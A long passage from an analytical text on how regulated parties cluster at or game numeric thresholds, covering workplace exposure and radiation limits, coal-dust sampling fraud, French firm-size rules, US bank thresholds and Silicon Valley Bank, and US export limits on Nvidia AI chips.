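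The correlation with exposure is weaker evidence than it looks, because factories usually control very toxic substances more tightly. Low limits and low exposures would therefore go together even if the committee thought only about health. The 1986 figure may also be inflated, because for that list Roach and Rappaport included only exposures at or below the limit. Their finding that people fell ill at permitted levels is stronger evidence against the limits, although many of the groups were tiny and some of the effects were mild.

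Herbert Stokinger, a former chairman of the committee, replied to the critics in 1988 that in more than 40 years there had been no case of serious harm where employers kept to the limits. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the committee had cut its limit for vinyl chloride from 500 ppm to 5. Some of their best evidence came from Stokinger himself, who in 1968 had praised limits based on industrial experience as "realistic" because they avoided large safety factors and "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". Another former chairman, Hervey Elkins, hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants.

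The same complaint does not apply to the association's current benzene limit. The ACGIH set its first limit at 100 ppm in 1946 (*Exposure to benzene at work and the risk of leukemia*) and has since lowered it to 0.02 ppm (*Leukemia risk assessment of exposure to low-levels of benzene*). When the association proposed the latest cut, the trade magazine OHS (2022) reported measurements showing that 94.5 percent of workers were exposed above the proposed limit and only 1.6 percent above OSHA's limit of 1 ppm. Only 1.3 percent were between 0.5 and 1 ppm, so employers do not seem to have been keeping exposures just under the legal limit.

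### Limits frozen since 1971

The association updates its list every year, but OSHA cannot copy the changes. Its two-year period for adopting existing standards ended in 1973, and it must now find a significant risk and prove that industry can comply before it sets each new limit.

In 1989 OSHA tried to set hundreds of exposure limits at once. It lowered 212 limits and added 164, using a recent ACGIH list to decide which substances to cover. It reviewed more than 2,000 studies, surveyed 5,700 firms and predicted that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. For most substances it looked for evidence of harm below the old limit and then applied a safety factor, without calculating the risk.

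Some companies sued because they thought the evidence was too general, and some unions sued because they thought several limits were too weak. They challenged only 23 of the 428 limits in OSHA's rule, but in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out all 428, and the old limits came back into force. The court held that OSHA had not explained how large each risk was, why it had chosen each safety factor, or whether each industry could comply.

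The court's demands were a reasonable reading of the benzene decision, but OSHA lacked the resources to meet them for hundreds of chemicals. In 1995 the agency tried again with a list of 60 priority substances. It cut the list to 20, then to seven, studied those for several years and issued no new limits. Exposures to some of the seven had already fallen, and OSHA decided that the remaining analysis for others would take too many resources.

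By 2014 OSHA had limits for about 470 substances, most of them unchanged since 1971 and based largely on short-term effects. An industry group estimated that about 8,300 chemicals were in significant commercial use. According to EPA slides (2023), OSHA has set its own numeric limits for 18 substances since 1970, while Germany's list has more than 1,200 substances.

OSHA can also fall back on a standard in Kaplow's sense, employers' "general duty" to protect workers from recognised hazards, but it rarely does so for chemicals. Of the 19,894 general-duty violations that federal and state inspectors cited between 1998 and 2008, only 30 involved exposure above an ACGIH limit.

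### Radiation limits

Regulators have cut radiation limits several times. In the 1930s, US experts let workers receive about 0.1 roentgen a day, or roughly 300 millisieverts a year in modern units. They believed the body could tolerate this amount indefinitely. They reduced the limit to about 150 millisieverts around 1950 and to an average of 50 later that decade, as they grew more worried about genetic damage and began to doubt that any dose was harmless. In 1990, after longer follow-up of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed more cancer than expected, the international body that recommends limits lowered its recommendation to an average of 20, but the US limit stayed at 50.

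All the later limits are based on the "linear no-threshold" model, the straight line through zero that OSHA used for benzene. The international body estimates the extra cancer risk at about 4 percent per 1,000 millisieverts. A worker who received 20 millisieverts a year for 45 years would have an extra risk of nearly 4 percent, far above one in a thousand. Few workers receive anywhere near that dose, because regulators also require employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the limit.

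Critics of the model argue that cells repair damage from small doses, and that the fear of tiny risks makes nuclear power needlessly expensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon the model in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump called the model flawed and ordered the commission to reconsider both it and the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule. He told the commission to propose new rules within nine months and complete them within 18, by late November 2026. In January 2026 the Energy Department, which regulates its own nuclear sites, dropped the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement from its policies. Without that requirement, people's protection depends more on the numeric limit.

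### Coal dust and self-sampling

Breathing coal dust for years causes black lung, an incurable disease. A 1969 law limited dust in coal mines to 3 milligrams per cubic metre of air, falling to 2 milligrams at the end of 1972. The lower figure came from British research suggesting that hardly any miners would develop the more advanced stages of the disease after 35 years at that level. The mining companies bound by the limit also took most of the dust measurements.

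Mine operators had to sample the air regularly by having miners wear a small pump that drew air through a filter. They mailed the filter to the government, which weighed it. Operators could easily cheat by hanging the pump in clean air, switching it off for part of the shift or mining less coal that day.

In 1984 the researchers Leslie Boden and Morris Gold examined operators' readings and found more very low ones than honest sampling would plausibly produce. A pump hung in clean air gives a reading near zero, so an investigator who looked for an excess of readings just below the limit of 2 milligrams could have missed the fraud. Inspectors' own samples are an imperfect check, because an operator can slow production or improve the ventilation when an inspector arrives.

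In 1991 Peabody Coal, then the country's largest coal producer, pleaded guilty to tampering with dust samples and paid a $500,000 fine. A few months later the government accused about 500 companies of tampering, after finding thousands of filters with pale centres, as if somebody had blown the dust off. The companies replied that rough handling, such as dropping the filter case, could have the same effect. A judge found that the government had not proved deliberate tampering, and an appeals court upheld the outcome in 1998. That year the Louisville *Courier-Journal* interviewed more than 200 miners, nearly all of whom said that cheating was common. The pale centres were poor evidence against any one company, but the miners' accounts suggest that the government's suspicion was sound.

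In 2014 the government tightened the rules, lowering the limit to 1.5 milligrams starting in August 2016 and requiring operators to sample whole shifts when production was close to normal. Miners in the dustiest jobs now wear a monitor that displays the dust level during the shift, and the operator has to send its data to the government electronically. One sample taken by an inspector is now enough for a violation if it exceeds the limit by more than an allowance for measurement error. Inspectors previously averaged several samples in most cases, so low readings could cancel out a high one.

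Mine operators still take most of the dust samples. In 2018 a grand jury indicted eight former managers and safety officials of Armstrong Coal, accusing them of faking samples at two Kentucky mines before and during the changeover to the new rules. That year government researchers reported that about one in five veteran miners in central Appalachia had black lung. Fraud may be one reason. Another may be that miners there were cutting through more rock to reach thin coal seams, and rock dust contains silica, which damages the lungs more than coal dust does. Weighing the dust on a filter doesn't show how much of it is silica.

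## Size limits for firms and banks

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and far more firms report 49 employees than 50 in their tax records. Some economists have used this gap to estimate what the laws cost the French economy. Others have replied that many of the firms reporting 49 employees really had more. If they are right, firms misreported their headcount, even though it should be easier to check than the dust in a coal mine.

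### The French duties at 50

France introduced works councils, in which elected employees meet with management, in 1945 for firms with at least 100 employees. It lowered the threshold to 50 a year later, and lawmakers then attached other duties to the same number. In the 2000s, a firm that reached 50 employees also had to create a health and safety committee, set up a profit-sharing plan and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts. Laying off ten or more people at once also became more expensive. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) estimate the direct cost for a typical firm at tens of thousands of euros.

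In the legal headcount, two half-time employees count as one, and temporary staff count in proportion to the time they worked. For most of this period, a firm had to create a works council only after it had a headcount of 50 or more for at least 12 months of the previous three years. It then had a year to hold the election.

### How to measure clustering

An economist starts by counting the firms of each size. The next step is to fit a smooth curve to the sizes well away from the threshold, which gives an estimate of how many firms of each size there would be without it. The fit has to leave out sizes near the threshold, because a spike or a gap there would distort the curve, as Lakens said had happened with p-values. The economist then compares the actual counts with the curve. The numbers in this table are invented:

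| Employees | Firms expected from the curve | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 108 | 108 | 0 |
| 47 | 104 | 110 | +6 |
| 48 | 100 | 125 | +25 |
| 49 | 96 | 165 | +69 |
| 50 | 93 | 38 | −55 |
| 51 | 90 | 60 | −30 |
| 52 | 87 | 77 | −10 |
| 53 | 84 | 79 | −5 |
| 54 | 81 | 81 | 0 |

There are 100 more firms than expected below the threshold and 100 fewer above it, which suggests that 100 firms stayed small to avoid the duties. The range of sizes with missing firms indicates how much profit they gave up. Suppose each additional employee would add €5,000 a year to profit. A firm that would otherwise have had 53 employees loses €20,000 a year by staying at 49, so it must expect the duties to cost at least that much. No firm that would have had 54 employees stayed below the threshold, so none of them expects the duties to cost more than €25,000.

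If the duties cost every firm the same and every firm could choose its size exactly, no firm would have 50 to 53 employees. Real data always contain some firms in this range. Their owners may mind the duties less, the firms may still be growing, or the data may be wrong.

### An estimate of 3.4 percent of GDP

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) applied a more elaborate version of this method to the tax returns of about 200,000 French manufacturing firms. In most countries, the number of firms falls by a constant proportion each time firm size doubles. This pattern, a power law, appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The French line bulges just below 50 employees, dips from 50 to about 58, and then continues at the same slope but at a lower level.

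The drop to a lower level matters most for the estimate. A fixed cost of crossing the threshold would produce a bulge and a dip but would not make large firms smaller. A cost per employee would shrink every firm above the threshold, lowering the rest of the line. From the size of the drop, Garicano and colleagues calculated that the duties act like a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

The bulge was smaller than a 2.3 percent tax alone would produce, so the model gave a negative fixed cost, equal to about 94 percent of one worker's annual wage. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the record-keeping the law requires may help firms run more efficiently. That is possible, but the negative cost could also mean that the model leaves something out.

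Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, had instead modelled the duties as a payroll tax plus a one-time cost that a firm pays when it first reaches 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues objected that firms that had been above 50 in the previous five years still clustered at 49. Those firms would already have paid any one-time cost, so they should have had less reason to stay small.

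To get from a labour tax to a loss of GDP, Garicano and colleagues used a model in which better managers run larger firms. The result depends heavily on wages:

- If wages can fall freely, employers pass most of the cost on to workers, and the loss is 1.3 percent of GDP. Nearly all of that is the cost of complying. The output lost because firms are the wrong size is only 0.02 percent of GDP.
- If wages fall by only 70 percent of that amount, because of France's minimum wage and strong unions, about 140,000 jobs disappear and the loss is 3.4 percent. This is their main estimate.
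- If wages can't fall at all, the loss is more than 5 percent, according to an earlier draft.

The 2.3 percent figure also depends on an assumption about how quickly a firm's efficiency declines as it grows. Other published values for that rate would give a tax of 0.7 to 5.9 percent. The estimate also includes costs but not benefits. Garicano and colleagues found no drop in wages above 50 employees. A drop would have suggested that workers valued the protections enough to accept lower pay. They acknowledge that this test would miss benefits to the public, such as lower healthcare costs from fewer accidents.

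### Firms with 53 employees that reported 49

Employers report their own headcount on the tax returns. Garicano and colleagues considered whether employers might lie about it, but thought lying couldn't explain much. Employers who lied risked heavy fines and prison, France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees, and workers are hard to hide.

Askenazy and colleagues replied that an employer can understate its headcount on the tax return without hiding any workers. That headcount generally doesn't affect how much tax a firm owes, so tax inspectors ignore it and a wrong number leads to no fine. Labour inspectors look for a different offence, leaving workers off the social security records. France's national statistics institute considered the tax-return headcount so unreliable that from 2008 it replaced most of the figures with numbers from other sources.

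Social security records list every job with its start and end dates, and employers face large fines for errors. Askenazy and colleagues used these records to recalculate each firm's headcount by the tax return's definition, and the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

They then compared the two headcounts firm by firm. Even far from the threshold, the numbers matched in only 10 to 20 percent of cases, which means many errors are innocent. But the share of firms reporting too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, and so on, so that they reported 49. Some firms with more than 70 employees also reported 49.

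Errors in the social security records could also have hidden a real spike by giving firms that truly had 49 employees a recalculated headcount slightly above or below 49. If so, an unusual number of firms with a recalculated headcount of 48 should have reported 49. Askenazy and colleagues found no such excess, which is strong evidence that employers deliberately reported 49.

It's less obvious what the employers gained, since the law on works councils doesn't use the tax-return headcount. But the legal headcount is hard to calculate and isn't published, while the tax-return headcount is available online, so a union looking for firms that ought to have a works council would start there. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent when the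 tax-return headcount passed 49. The share hardly changed when the full-time equivalent headcount, which the law uses, passed 50.

Garicano and colleagues had two other reasons to think firms really were staying small. Investment per worker and hours per worker rise just below 50 employees, as they would if firms were buying machines and paying overtime to avoid hiring. But under-reporting can create the same pattern. A firm with 53 employees that reports 49 will appear to invest 8 percent more per worker than it does.

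Their other reason is harder to dismiss. In an online appendix, they repeated the analysis with social security data and found a weaker spike but almost the same cost per employee, because they estimate the cost from how much lower the line is above 50 employees, not from the spike. They fitted the line to firms with 10 to 1,000 employees, while the graphs in which Askenazy and colleagues found a smooth distribution cover only 30 to 70. A small drop could be hard to see over such a short range. However, more than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalent employees had filed no works council election report, and the duty can't cost firms much if many of them ignore it.

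The spike therefore seems to be mostly a reporting effect, and the 3.4 percent estimate is doubtful, though not clearly wrong. Firms that under-reported later grew about as fast as similar firms that didn't, which suggests the threshold did little to slow their growth.

The government nevertheless cited the estimate when it loosened the rules in 2019. Several duties, including profit-sharing, now begin only after a firm has spent five consecutive years at or above the threshold. This helps firms that cross the threshold only briefly, but it gives a firm in its fifth year a new reason to report 49 employees.

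### The $50 billion threshold for banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Congress wanted closer supervision of banks whose failure could damage the economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to meet stricter standards, but did not stop banks from growing past that size. The standards included stress tests (simulations of how a bank would fare in a severe recession) and plans for winding the bank up if it failed.

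Congress published no analysis showing that banks became dangerous at $50 billion. The threshold was a round number that covered roughly three dozen banks. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, later called it a mistake and favoured a higher figure. In 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the governor who then led bank supervision at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), suggested $100 billion.

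Some banks did limit their growth to stay under the $50 billion threshold. New York Community Bancorp had about $49 billion in assets at the end of both 2016 and 2017, and its managers told investors that they were keeping it below the line. But too few banks were near $50 billion to estimate the distribution of bank sizes there reliably. Many more are near $10 billion, where Dodd-Frank imposed lighter duties. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, measured clustering below the Dodd-Frank thresholds and inferred regulatory costs that were substantial, but well below what banks claimed.

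Banks also lobbied to change the threshold. In 2015 the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, which then had about $40 billion in assets, asked the Senate to raise it and said banks of that size posed no risk to the financial system. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. The Fed could still apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion where it saw a need, and in 2019 it relaxed many of those standards.

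### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. They had asked to withdraw another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, which put it below the new threshold but far above the old one.

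The Fed published a review that April, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers first, and then Fed supervisors, who had been slow to see the problems and insist on fixes. It also concluded that the changes after 2018 had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have fallen short of the required amount of easily sold assets by about 9 percent in December 2022 and about 17 percent in February 2023. Under the new rules, its first stress test wasn't due until 2024.

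The Fed's inspector general found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth, and that the Fed had badly handled the bank's move from one supervisory group to another. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, emphasised poor management and regulators who took too long to escalate.

Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes as Barr's predecessor, and Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, blamed supervision rather than the rules. They had a good case. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and supervisors already had the power to act on them. The Fed's standard stress test in 2022 assumed falling interest rates, so it would have missed the main danger, which was rising rates. Rules on liquid assets assume that a bank loses some of its deposits over 30 days, so they weren't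 designed for a bank that could lose most of them in two days.

But the threshold affected supervision too. Under the $50 billion rule, Silicon Valley Bank would have faced stricter standards from about 2018, before its fastest growth. Supervisors would have had more time to find the problems, and a shortfall in liquid assets would have been a violation that they could not easily put off addressing. The bank's failure also showed that total assets are a poor proxy for how likely a bank is to fail, and a better one for how much damage its failure would do.

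### Adjusting for inflation

A dollar threshold becomes stricter as prices rise, because a bank whose assets only keep up with inflation will eventually cross it. Regulators can prevent this by indexing the threshold, or raising it on a fixed schedule in line with a published statistic. Banks can then predict the changes, and nobody has to lobby for them.

Indexing would have made little difference to the dispute over the 2018 law. Adjusted for inflation, $50 billion in 2010 was about $58 billion in 2018, and a threshold that grew with the US economy would have been a little under $70 billion. By choosing $250 billion, Congress decided that most of the banks in between were safe enough for lighter rules.

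The Fed is considering adjusting the fixed-dollar thresholds in regulations that it alone controls every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. At 3 percent inflation, a $100 billion threshold would rise to about $116 billion at the first adjustment. Just before that adjustment, the threshold would be worth only about $86 billion in the dollars of the year it was set.

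*Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that banks would prefer to index the thresholds for tougher capital rules to economic growth. With 3 percent inflation and 2 percent real growth, a $100 billion threshold would rise over 20 years to $181 billion if indexed to prices and $268 billion if indexed to nominal GDP. Growth is the better index if the threshold is meant to track a bank's size relative to the economy, and inflation is better if it is meant to track the real value of the deposits at risk. Neither method tests whether the original threshold was right.

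Berry (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Fed also plans one-off increases to the thresholds, so banks will have to be bigger before tougher standards apply. Bowman now holds the post that Barr and Quarles held. Walker (2026) calculated in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* that updating the thresholds could ease requirements for six banks, and that American Express and Deutsche Bank's US business would be among those gaining most.

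### Moving a threshold after firms cluster

A regulator who notices firms clustering at a threshold may want to move it, but the firms might then move to the new one. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He 2026) tested this in a computer simulation. Each simulated market has 80 firms, which learn by trial and error over 240 rounds and copy profitable rivals. They choose among seven strategies that range from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. The simulation separately tracks how close each firm's conduct is to the limit and how close the regulator perceives it to be, the same distinction that divided the French economists.

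| Rule | Firms really just inside the limit | Firms that appear to be | Harm to consumers (model's own scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 37% | 28% | 0.175 |
| Precise and fixed | 41% | 40% | 0.202 |
| Precise, updated when harm or clustering rises | 41% | 40% | 0.194 |
| Precise and updated, with random audits and checks for harm | 38% | 37% | 0.177 |

Updating the rule reduced harm by about 4 percent but had no clear effect on clustering. Adding randomised audits and checks for actual harm, without increasing the expected number of audits, reduced both harm and clustering. Most of the improvement came from the checks for harm. Without them, harm in the simulation went back up to 0.197, compared with 0.179 without the randomised audits.

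A simulation like this can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a pattern, but not how often real firms behave that way, because the author chose what each strategy costs and how much harm it does, and made strategies near the limit cheap and fairly harmful. The low harm under the vague rule is also partly built in, since the author assumed that precise rules make loopholes more damaging. Some results also depend on definitions. The fourth rule no longer reduced clustering when the count included firms in a wider band below the limit.

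From 1967, France required firms with more than 100 employees to share part of any unusually high profits with their staff. Firms with such profits paid out an average of 10.5 percent of their pre-tax income. According to *The Effects of Mandatory Profit Sharing on Workers and Firms*, firms clustered at 100 employees until the government lowered the threshold to 50 in 1990, when the cluster disappeared completely. A firm with 99 employees could have shrunk enough to stay below a threshold of 95, but not one of 50.

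## Performance limits on exported AI chips

A chip company can adapt to a new limit more easily than a French employer can, because it can release a weaker version of its product within months. Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has limited which AI chips companies may sell to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has twice designed chips to fit just inside the limits, and both times the government responded by changing what it measured.

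The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets the limits. A chip that reaches them needs an export licence, so formally they are triggers for a licence review. But the bureau at first reviewed most applications for China under a "presumption of denial", so in practice the limits were hard limits.

### Total processing performance

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying and adding numbers, and they work faster on shorter numbers, which have fewer binary digits, or bits. The same chip can therefore have several speeds. The bureau allows for this by multiplying speed by length:

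total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It performs 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. If a chip's results differ by bit length, the highest is its TPP.

TPP is a theoretical maximum that assumes every part of the chip is working at once. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters take the speed from the manufacturer's manual or brochure. The bureau introduced the name TPP and a clearer formula a year later, because companies had complained that the first rule didn't define an "operation".

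### A limit drawn around the A100

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The A100 was 4 percent above the first threshold and exactly at the second.

This match was deliberate. On 26 August 2022 the government had told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered future chips whose peak performance and chip-to-chip rate reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". The bureau then seems to have rounded down. The rule gives the example of a chip that reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so both limits correspond to a round 600.

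The bureau wanted to restrict powerful chips because it was worried about weapons design, military planning and surveillance, but those concerns gave it no reason to choose 4,800 over 3,000 or 8,000. Like many of the workplace limits, the figure reflected what the industry could already do.

The transfer rate mattered because engineers train large models by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Limiting the rule to chips with a high rate also exempted chips made for video games. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, which went on sale that month, has a TPP of about 5,285 but no fast link to other chips.

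### The A800 and H800

In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, which had the A100's computing power but a transfer rate of 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023. Its TPP was 15,832, the same as the H100's and more than three times the limit, but Nvidia had cut its transfer rate from 900 GB/s to 400. Neither chip needed a licence, because the rule applied only to chips that reached both the computing power and transfer rate limits.

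A slower link delays training more when the chips spend a larger share of their time exchanging data. Suppose a group of H100s spends 80 percent of its time computing and 20 percent exchanging data over these links. At 400 GB/s the exchanges take 2.25 times as long, so the whole job takes 25 percent longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by having the chips compute and exchange data at the same time.

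The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said that certain chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", almost certainly referring to the 800 series. DeepSeek's V3 model supports that judgement. The Chinese company trained it on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024.

### Performance density

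The October 2023 rule dropped the transfer rate, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains, and made a TPP of 4,800 enough to require a licence. That covered the A800 and H800. But a company could now sell several smaller chips that together matched a restricted one, so the bureau added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

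The area counts only chips made with three-dimensional transistors. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. The bureau set its main density limit at 5.92, again just below the A100's figure, and applied it to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

Suppose Nvidia had cut the A100's design into two equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 2,496, under 4,800, but the density would still be 6.04, so both would need licences. If Nvidia had cut it into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248, below 1,600, and would be exempt. The buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips, which costs money and slows training.

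The rule also had a lower tier for data-centre chips, which covered two groups:

- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

A company could sell chips in the lower tier to China without a licence if it notified the bureau and the bureau did not object within 25 days. The lower tier was therefore a trigger for review in practice as well as in form.

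### The H20

Within weeks, Nvidia had planned three new data-centre chips for China, and it soon added a weaker version of the RTX 4090. On their published specifications, each falls just below a different limit:

| Chip | Measured value | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | TPP of 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.14 | 3.2 | 1.8% |
| L2 | TPP of 1,544 | 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090 D | TPP of 4,708 | 4,800 | 1.9% |

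The economists who studied French firms had to fit a curve to find clustering, but here it's visible in four product specifications.

The H20 was the most powerful of the three data-centre chips. Nvidia based it on the H100's design but disabled much of the computing circuitry. This lowered its density as well as its TPP, because the density formula counts the whole area of the chip, including the disabled parts. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 and kept the full 900 GB/s link, since the new rule limited neither.

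The next table compares Nvidia's main server chips. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read from its memory.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within 2022 limits? | Within 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | No | No |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | Yes | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | No | No |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
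| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | No | No |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's computing power, which makes it a poor chip for most training, but it is much better suited to running a finished model. To write each word or part of a word, a chip must read through the model's stored numbers. If those take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them at most 48 times a second and an H20 57 times, so the H20 can answer a single user about 20 percent faster. Working at that speed takes only about 8 trillion operations per second, and the H20 can perform 296 trillion at 8 bits. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because each reading of the model then supports many calculations.

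### A letter about memory

For more than a year, the government did not restrict exports of the H20. In December 2024 the bureau restricted exports of fast memory sold on its own, but not memory packaged with a processor, as the H20's is.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the chip-to-chip rate that the bureau had dropped as a criterion 18 months earlier. Like the August 2022 letter, this one defined its limits by reference to a product, and the bureau didn't publish a number afterwards.

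Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and components it could no longer use, according to Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025* (2025), a summary of the company's quarterly report. Three months after stopping the sales, the government assured Nvidia that it could resume them (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales (Daily Sabah, *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*). By late October Nvidia had sold only about $50 million worth of H20s under the new licences.

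### Compliance or circumvention

Nvidia told Reuters in 2022 that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second phrase referred to the rule's wording, which covered any chip that was "programmable" to reach 600 GB/s. Nvidia's position was that it had designed a product to comply with a limit the government had published.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they designed a chip around a "cut line" in a way that still gave China AI capability, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the rule covering the A800 came 11 months after the chip was announced, and the letter covering the H20 came about 17 months after the first reports of that chip.

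Both sides were right about the 800 series: Nvidia obeyed the rule exactly, and China still got nearly the training capability that the rule was meant to deny it. The charge of circumvention is weaker for the H20, because the 2023 rule was mainly about training and Nvidia cut the chip's computing power to 85 percent below the H100's to comply.

The H20 became more worrying because newer AI models rely more on being run over and over, which the H20 does well. These models work through a problem by writing long chains of intermediate text, and developers train them partly by having them attempt the same problems many times.

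A lower performance threshold would not have stopped either redesign. The H800 was already far above 4,800 and was exempt only because of its transfer rate. A lower limit on that rate would have helped more. In the earlier example, cutting the link to 200 GB/s would have made training take 70 percent longer instead of 25 percent. But the simpler solution was to stop requiring that a chip exceed both limits before it was controlled, as the bureau did in 2023.

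The bureau's main mistake with the H20 was measuring the wrong thing. Even if it had lowered its limits until Nvidia could sell only chips with a TPP below 1,600, a chip just under that limit could still perform almost 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 25 times what the single user in the example needs. To slow the chip at that task, the bureau would have had to limit memory bandwidth.

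The bureau took the numbers for its limits from a product and published no estimate of how much danger a chip at 4,800 adds compared with one at 2,400. Without such an estimate, nobody can say whether the limits were too strict or too lax, even for training.

### The 2026 limits

On 8 December 2025, eight months after the government restricted the H20, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The government would take 25 percent of the sales. The president had met China's leader, Xi Jinping, and Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for months. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, gave a more technical reason. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

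The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates the MI325X's TPP as 20,800 (1,300 × 16), and the chip's memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. The bureau set the new limits just above an existing chip's specifications to let it through, whereas in 2022 it had chosen a limit that would restrict an existing chip.

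The rule now limited memory bandwidth, the feature Nvidia had improved in the H20. It also made another China-only design much harder to sell:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule.
- Shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers, so a chip with no US sales has a quota of zero.
- The company has to explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.
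- An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before export, so the bureau no longer relies on a brochure.

These conditions address strategic redesign more directly than changing the numbers again would have. The drawback is that adding chips to the eligible list requires a new rule.

The 2023 limits still determine which chips need a licence. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that this requirement also applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Crowell & Moring (2026), *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). A November rule tightened licensing for third-party data centres abroad (Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That rule was mainly about who can use the chips and where. The bureau has formally repealed a January 2025 rule that would have capped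 the total processing performance exported to most countries (Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

In November a congressional committee released records showing that the department had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). Far fewer seem to have arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company didn't explain why, but China had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

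## Training compute limits in AI law

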